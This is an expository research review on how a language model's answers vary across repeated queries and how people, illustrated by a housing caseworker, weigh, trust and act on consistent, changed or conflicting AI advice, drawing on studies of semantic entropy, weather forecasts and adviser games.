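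Free-text answers are harder to count because the same answer can appear in different words. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample about ten answers and group those that mean the same thing, checking whether each answer implies the other. They then calculate how spread out the answers are over the groups:

semantic entropy = −sum of p × log(p) over all groups

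Here p is a group's share of the answers. A fuller version also uses the model's own probabilities. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they split five to five between two meanings, it is 0.69. When asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the right variant and sometimes a wrong one with a nearly identical name. High entropy is a sign that such answers are unreliable.

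Researchers often score a warning signal like this by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and a version that ignored meaning averaged 0.69. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong.

### Errors that every draw repeats

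Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how poorly semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats. They called an error self-consistent if the model repeated it in all 15 further samples. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors and 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost directly from the definition, since a repeated mistake has the same zero entropy as a repeated right answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones. If that trend continues, asking again will reveal a smaller share of errors as models get larger.

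Reasoning before answering also seems to make a model's errors more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 38% to 51%. The models were also right more often, and the share of questions on which they failed in most attempts fell by a factor of 2.7 on average. An overseer would therefore see fewer errors from a reasoning model, but disagreement between its answers would be a less dependable warning of them.

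On hard questions, a model can give nearly the same answer every time and still often be wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed 50 sampled answers per question on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. In a smaller check on 48 of the questions, the figure for Claude Opus 4.7 was 36%. A few of the answer keys may be wrong, and error rates on routine questions should be much lower. Across all the GPT models and tests in the main study, higher agreement was associated with higher accuracy, but only weakly to moderately (correlations of 0.20 to 0.59).

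Voting can also lower a model's accuracy on difficult questions. In the two-kinds example, a majority of five is right on 6% of the difficult questions, compared with 20% for a single draw. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) found this pattern in two small models on GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 draws lowered expected accuracy on 57% of the questions for one model and 66% for the other. Average accuracy still rose slightly for both models because the gains on other questions were larger.

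A different model offers a partly independent opinion. Tan and colleagues found that a large Llama model consistently repeated only 9.6% of a Qwen model's self-consistent errors on open-ended questions. In Ding's study, however, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option on ten of the 14 multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, about twice as often as expected by chance. Agreement between two models is usually better evidence than agreement between two answers from one model, but weaker evidence than agreement between two independent experts.

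### New evidence or another draw

When a model tells a caseworker "approve" and then "reject" for an unchanged file, the second answer deserves no more weight than the first, because both come from the same source with the same information. If the model errs equally often in both directions, the two answers cancel out, and the caseworker should decide as if there had been no advice.

Suppose the caseworker adds a missing payslip before asking again. The new answer should get more weight than the old one because it draws on more information. In the living-costs example, if the payslip reduces the bias from £6 to £2, the expected squared error of a single answer falls from 136 to 104. Most of the remaining error is noise, so a single changed answer doesn't prove that the payslip caused the change. The caseworker could ask ten times with the payslip and ten times without it. If the AI approved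 three times without the payslip and nine times with it, the payslip probably caused the increase.

A model may also change its answer and give a reason, such as having counted the rent twice. The caseworker can check this against the file, and if the correction holds, it should count as new evidence. A revision with no checkable reason deserves little extra weight. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had models revise their estimates after being shown only their own previous answers, accuracy barely improved. When five copies of a model were shown one another's answers and revised their estimates, the spread fell by 93%, but the error they shared hardly changed. Agreement after models exchange answers is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement among answers generated separately.

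Pressure adds no new evidence, and the reversals it produced in *Jagged Judges* were mostly for the worse. A new answer given after "are you sure?" may therefore deserve less weight than the one it replaced.

### When to stop asking

Repeated draws give a fair picture of a model's answers only if the decision to stop doesn't depend on which answer is ahead. The simplest neutral rule is to fix the number of draws in advance. Other rules stop early when the result is clear. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) describes several that use only the number of votes for each answer and treat "approve" and "reject" alike.

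One of these rules starts by assuming that every possible split between the two leading answers is equally likely. After each draw, it calculates the probability that the current leader is the model's more common answer, and stops when that probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, it stops after four unanimous draws, when the probability is 97%. If one of the first four draws differs from the other three, the rule continues at least until the count reaches 6–1.

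Rules that stop at a consensus find the answer the model gives most often, which may not be the true one. In a simulation using existing answers, Ding found that stopping at a consensus used 60% fewer draws than always taking 50, with no loss of accuracy. The majority answer was wrong on 60% of the questions either way. Stopping once the model gives the answer you want biases the result, which may then not even be the model's most common answer.

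### More, less or equal weight

How an overseer should react to inconsistency depends on what they believed beforehand. Suppose the caseworker assumed that the noise in the cost estimates was only £3. A single estimate would then have an expected squared error of 45 and should get a weight of 0.69. If repeated answers show that the noise is £10, the right weight for a single estimate drops to 0.42. The caseworker should rely on the advice less because it is less accurate than they had assumed.

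A caseworker who already knew that the noise was £10 would expect two answers to differ by about £11, so a gap of that size would be no reason to trust the model less. Each answer on its own still deserves a weight of 0.42. The mean of the two deserves 0.54, because averaging cancels some of the noise. Discarding both answers because they differ would waste the information they provide together.

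With yes-or-no advice, a split among the model's answers suggests that the question is hard for the model. That can justify relying on the model less in that case, even if the overseer's opinion of it hasn't changed. Unanimous answers justify more reliance, but how much more depends on how often the model repeats its mistakes. The housing office could find out by running old files with known outcomes through the model several times each and counting how often the unanimous answers were wrong.

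## Do people trust an adviser less after it changes its advice?

When a model's recommendation on the same case changes from "approve" on Monday to "reject" on Tuesday, caseworkers are more likely to treat the change as a sign of how good the model is than to calculate how much weight to give its advice. Most experiments on this reaction used human advisers, weather forecasts or simple computer programs, so whether their results apply to language models depends partly on why the advice changed in each experiment.

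### Consistency as a sign of skill

The economists Falk and Zimmermann argue in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017) that people see consistent answers as a sign of ability, and that this gives advisers a reason to be consistent. The details here come from an earlier version, *Preferences for Consistency* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2011).

In one model, a person chooses publicly between red and blue in each of two periods, and the best option stays the same. Skilled people know which option is best, while unskilled people get an unreliable hint before each choice, and the two hints may conflict. Only an unskilled person has a reason to switch, so an audience that sees a switch infers a lack of skill.

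Someone whose hints conflict may therefore repeat the first choice even if the second hint is better. They will do so if

share of skilled people × importance of reputation ≥ 1 − 2 × probability that the first choice is right

Suppose a person's first hint is right 60% of the time and the second 70%. If the hints conflict, the first choice has a 39% chance of being right, so switching would raise the person's chance of being right by 22 percentage points. If half of all people are skilled, an unskilled person will still stick with the first choice when avoiding others being certain they are unskilled matters to them at least 0.43 times as much as choosing correctly.

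In the experiment, students in Bonn did a deliberately dull task. They saw two texts for a minute each and estimated how often the letter "e" appeared, knowing that the number was the same in both. Another 32 students each chose one of two estimators for a third task and earned more if that person did well. They knew only how far apart each estimator's two estimates were, and 75% chose the estimator with the smaller gap. An estimator whose estimates were within five of each other had about a 70% chance of being chosen, compared with about 22% for one whose estimates were more than 31 apart.

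This preference made sense when estimators had no motive to look consistent. In a control group without principals, estimators with smaller gaps were also more accurate (the correlation between gap and error was 0.43). The average gap was 53.8 in that group and 17.3 among estimators who knew a principal would judge them. In the second group, the gap no longer predicted accuracy.

A language model can also be consistent for reasons unrelated to skill. A fixed random seed makes its answers repeatable, and a model tends to repeat an earlier answer that is still in the chat. If a housing office chose the model with the fewest reversals, it could make the same mistake as the principals who rewarded a small gap after estimators had learned to produce one.

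The overseer may want to look consistent too. In another of Falk and Zimmermann's experiments, 54 students estimated the number of peas in a bowl with the help of the average estimate from an earlier group. Students who had already given the experimenter an estimate ended up further from that average than students who had only looked at the bowl. A caseworker who has recorded "approve" may likewise resist a model's change to "reject", even if they trust the model as much as before.

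### Snow forecasts that change

Weather forecasts usually change for a good reason, because later forecasts use newer data. Even so, forecasters sometimes hold back an update for fear of losing public trust. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) ran three experiments with students in Washington State to test whether such changes reduce trust.

Participants advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each of 24 rounds, they read Monday's and then Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday, made a decision, and then learned how much snow had fallen. They were to recommend closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost 2 points for each closure and 6 for staying open in deep snow, and could earn a cash bonus for points left at the end.

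Participants rated their trust on a six-point scale after each forecast and again after the outcome. The researchers called a pair of forecasts consistent if the two numbers matched, and accurate if Tuesday's number matched the snowfall. The table shows average trust after the outcome. The effect size is Cohen's d, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large.

| Experiment | People analysed | Trust in consistent / changed forecasts | Effect size | Trust in accurate / inaccurate forecasts | Effect size |
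|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 / 3.07 | 0.24 | 3.35 / 2.93 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 / 3.12 | 0.34 | 3.42 / 3.03 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.40 / 3.05 | 0.61 | 3.45 / 3.00 | 0.79 |

Changing a forecast reduced trust in all three experiments, but an inaccurate forecast reduced it more. Forecasters often have to choose between updating a forecast and keeping an old one that is probably wrong. In the first experiment, participants trusted changed but accurate forecasts more than unchanged but inaccurate ones (3.25 against 2.96). The same was true in the second (3.29 against 3.10). In the third, the difference was small enough to be due to chance (3.21 against 3.11).

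The penalty for a change was largest in the third experiment, where every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the decision the forecast implied. In the first two experiments, only half of the changes did. The experiments also differed in their participants and other details, so this comparison is only suggestive. But a change in a yes-or-no recommendation always reverses the decision, so the third experiment is probably the best guide to the caseworker's situation.

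An overseer usually has to decide before the outcome is known. A change in advice had a smaller effect on trust before the outcome was known (effect sizes of 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39) than afterwards. One reason may be that two different forecasts cannot both be right, so the outcome always exposed an error when the adviser had changed its forecast.

Participants also treated Tuesday's forecast as a replacement for Monday's, although nobody had told them that it used newer information. When the two forecasts differed, an extra inch in Tuesday's raised participants' own estimates by 0.79 to 0.85 inches, compared with 0.04 to 0.13 inches for an extra inch in Monday's.

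Changes in the forecast made some decisions more cautious. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, participants closed schools 23% of the time after a change and 9% after no change. The earlier forecast was six inches in half of the changed pairs, so some of the extra closures may have occurred because participants still gave that forecast a little weight.

Each fictional forecasting company was either always consistent or always inconsistent for six rounds. If participants had been learning to distrust the inconsistent companies, their ratings should have fallen from round to round. That happened in only one block of rounds. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people saw inconsistency as a flaw in the forecast rather than in the company that issued it.

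### Can probabilities soften the loss of trust?

The earlier experiments used small, matched changes. *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) instead used records from a real snowstorm, in which snowfall forecasts changed by as much as eight inches. Half of the 398 participants also saw a probability, such as a 30% chance of six inches or more. The researchers expected that forecast changes would reduce trust and that showing probabilities would make the reduction smaller.

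Trust did not fall when the forecasts changed. Each extra inch of change between forecasts lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, whereas each extra inch of error raised them by about 15%. Adding probabilities to the forecasts increased trust overall, slightly weakened the effect of errors, and strengthened the positive effect of changes from about 4% per inch to about 10%.

Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that changes alerted people to uncertainty and led to more cautious decisions. The cause is harder to isolate because the forecasts were realistic. The comparison held the size of the error and the forecast format constant, but pairs with large changes may have differed in other ways, such as the amount of snow forecast. Together, the two studies show that a change does not always reduce trust, and that its effect depends on what else people can learn from it.

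### The cost of never changing

An adviser who never changes their advice can also seem suspicious. For example, a financial adviser who recommends the same portfolio in every market might be earning a commission on it. Kamijo, Kishishita and Shimokawa (2026) use this example in *Damned if You Do, Damned if You Don't*, their study of how people respond when an adviser may be biased, poorly informed or both.

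In their game, a pot is either blue or red, with equal probability, and its color never changes. Three of its five balls are the same color as the pot. Each round, the adviser draws three balls, putting each one back before drawing the next, and names a color as a hint. The guesser then guesses the pot's color. Neither learns the answer until the end. Honest advisers earn points when the guess is right, while biased ones earn points whenever the guesser picks a particular color. The guesser knows only the probability that the adviser is honest, which was 50%, 80% or 100%.

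In theory, a guesser with no other information should follow every hint. Suppose half of all advisers are biased. An honest adviser's first three balls point to the right color 65% of the time, and a biased adviser's favorite color is right 50% of the time, so the first hint is right 57% of the time on average, which is better than chance. Later hints also carry some information as long as the adviser might be honest.

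The theory changes if guessers can draw balls of their own. In the model, biased advisers never revise, so a revision proves that the adviser is honest. But it also shows that the adviser's evidence is close to evenly split. If blue balls now lead by one, there is only a 60% chance that the pot is blue. A guesser who has privately seen two more red balls than blue should then guess red. A long run of identical hints is also a problem, because it makes bias more likely. With ten rounds and one private ball per round, always following the adviser is the best policy only if the probability of honesty is at least about 97%.

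Kamijo and colleagues tested these predictions with 262 participants. Guessers with no balls of their own followed about 75% of hints from a human adviser who might be biased, compared with the predicted 100%. The table shows how revision and repetition affected the log-odds of following a hint, with standard errors in brackets. Negative numbers mean guessers were less likely to follow the hint.

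| Adviser | Might be biased? | Effect of a revised hint | Effect of each further repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Yes | −0.846 (0.387) | −0.245 (0.092) |
| Computer | Yes | −0.746 (0.306) | −0.066 (0.035) |
| Human | No | −0.929 (0.445) | 0.186 (0.103) |
| Computer | No | −0.542 (0.567) | 0.252 (0.140) |

Based on the first row, a guesser who would otherwise follow a human adviser 75% of the time would do so 56% of the time after a revision, or 70% of the time after one more repetition of the same hint. Each further repetition lowers the rate again, and a revision restarts the count. On these estimates, guessers were slightly less likely to follow a fifth identical hint in a row than a hint that changed color.

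Guessers were less likely to follow a repeated hint only when the adviser might be biased, which fits the idea that they took repetition as a sign of bias. Revising a hint made them less likely to follow it even when they knew that the human adviser was honest. At the end of games in which the adviser might be biased, guessers also estimated the probability that the adviser was honest, and each change of hint raised that estimate by about 1.5 percentage points. A revision could therefore improve guessers' opinion of the adviser's motives and still make them less likely to follow the new hint.

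### Automated advisers

Kamijo and colleagues conclude that automated advice reduces the dilemma, but their evidence is stronger for advisers repeating their advice than for advisers revising it. When the adviser might be biased, guessers penalised a revision by a computer nearly as much as one by a human. The estimate for computers known to be honest is too imprecise to show that the penalty disappeared. The comparison on repetition also has a weakness, because games with possibly biased computers lasted 20 rounds while those with possibly biased humans lasted 10.

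Overall, guessers followed computers about 6 percentage points more often, but with a standard error of 3.5 points, there may be no real difference. The gap was clearer, at 15 points, when the adviser was actually biased. Some of the extra reliance on computers could therefore be reliance on bad advice.

Some reluctance to follow a revised hint was probably sensible. The researchers programmed the computers to name the wrong color 10% of the time and told guessers so. After a long run of blue hints, a sudden red one could easily be such an error. Honest human advisers, in 89.5% of their decisions, named the majority color among their latest three balls and ignored earlier ones. A blue hint and a red hint from such an adviser roughly cancel out, so the newer one deserves no special weight.

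Guessers who could draw one ball per round had better evidence than the pattern of hints. Their odds of following a hint were about six times as high when it matched the balls they had seen so far as when it did not. They also followed fewer wrong hints, and a revision no longer had a detectable effect. By analogy, a caseworker who can check a changed recommendation against the file may care less about the change itself.

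### Changed answers without new evidence

The advisers in the snow and pot experiments had new information each time they spoke. A language model asked the same question twice has no new information the second time, which limits what the results imply for AI. In the 2020 snow experiments, the second forecast was exactly right 50% of the time and the first 25%, so people were right to switch to the second. A caseworker who did the same with a chatbot would follow its latest answer, even though the second answer is no more likely to be right than the first.

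People might also judge a model more harshly for changing its answer on an unchanged file than a forecaster for updating a forecast, because the forecaster can point to new information. The caseworker's reaction could therefore depend on whether they know that the file is unchanged. A direct test would give overseers identical pairs of conflicting answers and vary only the stated reason for the change: new evidence, a corrected mistake, or a second run of the model on the same input.

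The letter-counting experiment is closer to asking an AI the same question again. Its estimators answered what was in effect the same question twice, and principals preferred estimators whose two answers agreed. But the principals were choosing a person for a later task, not deciding whether to follow an answer they had just read.

The snow forecasts predicted how much snow would fall and left the decision to the participant. Burgeno and Joslyn caution that people may tolerate changes less when an adviser tells them what to do, and they mention a study of Hurricane Katrina in which conflicting evacuation orders contributed to some residents' failure to leave. Advice to "approve" or "reject" also tells people what to do, so it is more like an evacuation order than a snow forecast.

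A small part of *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) provides some direct evidence on language models. Five participants used AI tools to answer whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, and why. The explanations differed in structure and emphasis, but the main answer stayed the same. Two participants indicated that their trust had not fallen. One of them said that after always getting the same main answer, "I wouldn't even check Google." The other took ten matching answers as a sign that the model was confident and might be drawing on a reliable source.

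Jupiter is denser, so this did no harm, but the same reasoning would lead people to over-rely on any error the model repeats. These are comments from a handful of people about an easy factual question, and they don't show how people react when the main answer changes.

### Reliance after an error

An overseer has a stronger reason to rely less on an adviser after learning that it was wrong than after seeing it change its answer. Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people might keep relying less on an algorithm long after it errs. *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) analyses data from 87 participants who forecast river levels for flood protection over ten rounds, beginning with a serious error in the advice. Everyone saw the same numbers, but half believed they came from an algorithm and half from a human expert.

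The first advice was badly wrong, and following it cost 30% of the starting budget. All later advice was good. From the first round to the second, the change in the weight of advice did not differ detectably between the algorithm and the expert. From the second round to the tenth, the weight on the algorithm's advice rose by 0.28 more than the weight on the expert's, or 0.32 more after adjusting for initial expectations.

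With so few participants, only the adjusted figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. Every participant also saw the early error. Without a comparison group whose adviser was good from the start, the study cannot show whether reliance recovered from the error or grew as it ordinarily does with an accurate algorithm.

Those participants learned the actual water level after every round. Caseworkers seldom get feedback so promptly, and *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that such feedback makes a large difference. In that study, participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers had instructed the model to argue for an assigned answer. In the first four conversations, the assigned answers were always right,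 right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group.

When participants got feedback after each conversation, they followed models with a record of right answers 67% of the time and models with a record of wrong answers 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the models with wrong records more often (48%) than those with right records (38%). Reliance generally started high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed language models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%), and a good record increased reliance on the models more than on the humans.

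People found it harder to judge an adviser of mixed quality. In the first experiment, which gave its 123 participants feedback, those whose model had always been right moved further toward its final advice than those whose model had been right half the time. The half-right group did not clearly differ from the group whose model had always been wrong.

The half-right model gave one position per question, so it did not contradict itself. When a model does contradict itself, an overseer can tell that at least one of its answers is wrong, even without ever learning which. Reversals could therefore give caseworkers some of the warning they would otherwise get from feedback. But they would see a reversal only if they asked again and the model did not repeat its error.

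### When a new model replaces the old one

If a provider's new model is more accurate on housing cases than the one it replaced, its answer deserves more weight than the old model's. If it is less accurate, the caseworker may keep trusting it because of the old model's record.

The first experiment by Jones and colleagues offers a partial parallel. In it, 24 participants had four conversations with a model that was right every time, then a fifth in which it argued for a wrong answer. They shifted toward the wrong answer by an estimated 46 points on the researchers' measure of confidence. Among 21 people whose model had been right only half the time before, the shift was 23 points.

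A good record may therefore have made the bad advice more persuasive, although the groups were small and the researchers do not report testing this difference directly. The final question was also the one each participant had felt least sure about, which would have made people easier to sway regardless of the model's record. Nobody had told them that the quality of the advice might change. If a provider announced its updates, overseers would at least have a reason to check the new model before relying on the old one's record.

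## What do people do with several conflicting AI answers shown together?

A housing office could run its model three times on every file and show the caseworker the three answers side by side. If two are "approve" and one is "reject", the caseworker has to choose between answers of the same age from the same source. They can't treat one as an update to the others, as people did with Tuesday's snow forecast.

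Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, ran one of the first experiments on showing people conflicting AI answers together. They first collected 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers by repeating a question, rewording it or asking the model whether its answer was correct. The answers in a pair most commonly differed only in wording, but some pairs gave different details for the same conclusion, and others reached different conclusions.

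In the experiment, researchers asked 252 people in the US and UK which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science (the United Kingdom). Participants answered once without help, then read one, two or three short passages that the researchers had edited from GPT-3.5's answers. Each passage named either the UK or Germany and supported that answer with details about the country's universities. The researchers arranged the right and wrong passages in 14 combinations and orders, and showed each arrangement to 18 people. Participants then answered three questions about the content, the first about the main answer, and rated how capable the AI seemed.

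### Does conflict lower people's opinion of the AI?

Participants who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable, by about 0.16 of a standard deviation, a small effect. Some did not trust the AI to give a real answer, while others found its reasoning sound even though its conclusions differed. Several thought the conflict arose because the AI had retrieved wrong information or become confused by conflicting sources, and did not think of the actual cause, random sampling.

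Some people take variety as a good sign. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025), the study with the question about Jupiter's density, had 19 participants, nearly all of them graduate students, who each worked on one of four questions. Each participant saw a single GPT-4 answer, ten plain answers, and ten answers with similar sentences highlighted in matching colors. Questionnaires about trust, workload and how human the model seemed showed no significant differences between the three displays, but a study this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

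Interview participants interpreted the variety differently. One, who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle, concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about." Another, who had asked who invented the light bulb, thought the varied answers showed that the model was knowledgeable because they contained more facts, "whether some of the facts are true or not." A third thought variation was human, since a person asked the same thing ten times would not repeat themselves word for word. Another participant trusted a larger set of answers because it would always contain something they approved of, which is close to answer shopping.

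Whether varied answers are a good sign depends on the question. Different answers to who invented the light bulb can each be partly right, because several people contributed to it. Participants welcomed disagreement more when they had asked for advice on work-life balance, where several suggestions can be useful together. But "approve" and "reject" can't both be right, and an overseer who takes that split as a sign of broad knowledge is likely to over-rely on the model.

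Research on weather forecasts suggests that any loss of trust may be brief if people learn the outcome. *The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions* (Su, Burgeno and Joslyn, 2021) used the same school-closing game as the earlier snow experiments, but showed 349 students two companies' forecasts at the same time. The forecasts matched in half of the analysed rounds, and in the rest they differed by two inches and fell on opposite sides of the six-inch line for closing schools.

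Before students knew the outcome, they trusted a forecast slightly less if the other one disagreed with it (2.95 against 3.11 on a six-point scale). Afterwards, disagreement no longer had a significant overall effect, and accuracy mattered far more (3.51 for accurate forecasts, 2.40 for inaccurate ones). Students even trusted a wrong forecast slightly more if the other company had disagreed with it (2.49 against 2.31). Su and colleagues suggest that the disagreement had prepared them for an error. A caseworker who never learns the outcome would not make this later judgment.

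### Do conflicting answers help people spot errors?

Lee and colleagues also measured the switch rate among participants who disagreed with the AI at the start. When three passages conflicted, the answer that two of them gave counts as the AI's answer. The measure excludes cases with two conflicting passages because they have no majority answer.

| Passages shown | Switched to a right AI answer | Switched to a wrong AI answer |
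|---|---|---|
| One | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three in agreement | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three, split two to one | 27 of 38 | 11 of 16 |

When shown a single passage or several that agreed, 54 of 57 people switched, compared with 38 of 54 shown three conflicting passages. Lee and colleagues conclude that conflict could encourage people to examine answers critically instead of following the AI. But people followed a wrong majority (69%) about as often as a right one (71%). Compared with agreeing passages, conflict kept about a quarter of the people who started with the right answer from giving it up, and about a quarter of those who started with a wrong answer from correcting it. People seem to have relied on the AI less overall without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

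The experiment was so small that it could have missed a real improvement. If 11 of 16 people follow a wrong majority, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 86%. The experiment also used only one question, to which Germany is a tempting wrong answer.

Tsuchiya and Baba, who found a drop in reliance when three AIs disagreed about strangers' incomes, collected far more decisions. In the main part of their study, 260 people made 50 predictions each. Depending on their group, they predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants saw advice from one, three or five decision trees, which are simple programs that make a prediction by working through a series of questions about the case. GPT-4o put the trees' reasons into words. Each tree was right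 on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

With three AIs, the reoffending and dating tasks showed the same pattern as the income task. A split among the AIs reduced how often people adopted correct advice, from 54% to 31% for reoffending and from 59% to 37% for dating. It also increased how often they kept a correct first answer, from 42% to 75% for reoffending and from 32% to 65% for dating. Accuracy after an initial disagreement was lower with a split in all three tasks, but the difference was statistically significant only for income.

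With five AIs, the researchers could compare a lone dissenter with a nearly even split:

| Task | Measure | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Right majority adopted | 99% | 80% | 31% |
| Income | Right first answers kept | 20% | 51% | 68% |
| Reoffending | Right majority adopted | 68% | 35% | 22% |
| Reoffending | Right first answers kept | 58% | 50% | 84% |
| Dating | Right majority adopted | 63% | 43% | 24% |
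| Dating | Right first answers kept | 44% | 62% | 67% |

Tsuchiya and Baba argue that even one dissenting AI can reduce the pressure to conform and make people reconsider. The income results support this best. One dissenter lowered the share of right advice people adopted by 19 percentage points but raised the share of right first answers they kept by 31 points. Accuracy after an initial disagreement was 75%, up from 56% with a unanimous panel, though that rise could be due to chance. The reoffending results conflict with the argument. One dissenter halved the share of right advice people adopted without helping them keep their own right answers, and accuracy fell from 67% to 37%. A dissenter reduces reliance on the majority, but these results don't show that it reliably helps people tell right majorities from wrong ones.

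People may also give a narrow majority too little weight. Opposing votes cancel out, so if the AIs' errors were independent, a 2–1 or 3–2 majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as a single AI. But on the income task, participants who disagreed with the advice switched to it 54% of the time when it came from a single AI, 44% when it came from a 2–1 majority and 30% when it came from a 3–2 majority. The order was the same in the other two tasks. The comparison is rough because different people saw each size of panel. Some of the extra reluctance may also have been sensible, since the AIs had learned from the same 500 cases and probably split on the hardest ones, where even the majority was less reliable.

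Mishra and colleagues summarise an earlier study with a similar finding. When a second opinion contradicted an AI, people relied on the AI less, whether or not it was right.

### Contradictions that give the error away

A conflict is more useful when part of it points to the right answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this in two stages in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In the first, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) to answer factual and mathematical questions. They could send as many messages as they liked. After three questions, they went through the same three again with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or telling the model to try again.

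In the first round, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong on 13 of 48 tasks, and participants submitted that wrong answer on nine of them. The follow-up prompts rarely changed participants' final answers, which were the same in both rounds on 44 of 47 tasks. On the other three, participants went from wrong to right, but on two of those ChatGPT had given the right answer the second time.

Asking ChatGPT again affected participants' confidence more than their answers. Confidence rose on 19 tasks and fell on eight. Participants said they became more confident when ChatGPT gave the same answer several times and less confident when it changed its answer.

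Some participants investigated the conflicts they noticed. One asked whether Tesla introduced its first car before or after the founding of Dropbox. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006, so the participant spent three more rounds checking individual facts and reached the right answer. Across both rounds of the study, participants submitted a right answer 11 times even though ChatGPT had given a wrong one. They had checked its sources in seven of these cases and used another method in the other four, such as asking repeatedly about one piece of information.

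In the second stage, 308 people each answered eight difficult questions using prepared responses from a fictional model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, and participants received no feedback. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both. The researchers used ChatGPT to write the explanations and did not add contradictions deliberately, but three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share about half.

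Participants agreed with a wrong answer 83.3% of the time when its explanation was consistent, 69.7% when the explanation contradicted itself, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradiction therefore roughly cancelled the persuasive effect of an explanation, but participants still agreed with the wrong answer most of the time.

None of the 12 explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the experiment did not test whether contradictions would also put people off right answers. The three inconsistent explanations were each for a different question, and people may have found those wrong answers less convincing for other reasons. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), a later study that also used Theta, analysed correctness and consistency as separate factors. Consistency affected how people rated Theta's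 justifications but had no reliable effect on people's accuracy.

In all three of the original contradictions, the later details pointed to the right answer. A reader who noticed the population figures could work out that the answer was no. A caseworker who sees only "approve" next to "reject" has no such details to use. But if each answer comes with reasons, the caseworker can check whether those reasons fit the file and support the recommendation.

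Seeing arguments for both sides can also make people less ready to accept a model's view. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), participants who saw a language model's arguments for each of two possible answers moved less toward the model's own guess than those who did not. They moved by 1.07 log odds on average instead of 1.60, enough to leave someone who began undecided 74% sure of the guess instead of 83%. In an exploratory analysis, participants who saw the arguments were also more accurate when the guess was wrong. But the researchers found no evidence that people working with the model were more accurate than the model alone.

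### When the answers agree

Showing several answers together also reveals when they agree, which may affect people more than conflict does. In Tsuchiya and Baba's panels, unanimous AIs were more often right, so agreement was a useful signal. Mishra and colleagues removed this link between agreement and accuracy in their used-car experiment. They asked GPT-5.1 to judge each price from the photographs alone, from the specifications alone and from both together. They then chose listings so that the verdict based on both was right 75% of the time, whether the other two verdicts agreed or conflicted.

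| Partial verdicts | Display | Right overall verdicts followed | Wrong overall verdicts overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| In agreement | Hidden | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| In agreement | Shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| In conflict | Hidden | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| In conflict | Shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

Showing people the partial verdicts changed almost nothing when the verdicts conflicted, which is when the researchers had expected it to help most. When the verdicts agreed, showing them made people follow the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. If people followed other AIs at the same rates, showing agreement would lower accuracy for any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

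People overrode wrong verdicts somewhat more often on the conflicting listings even when they could not see the conflict. Those cars may have looked more doubtful, or the difference may be due to chance, since only eight listings of each kind had wrong verdicts.

Mishra and colleagues suggest that participants may not have known how to interpret the conflict. Nothing on the screen presented it as a warning, and each explanation supported its own verdict without addressing why the other differed. Participants also received no feedback, so they couldn't learn whether conflict meant anything.

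The two partial verdicts came from the same model and could contain the same mistakes, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it looked. Warning people about this may not be enough. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after the researchers told them that only independent support should count.

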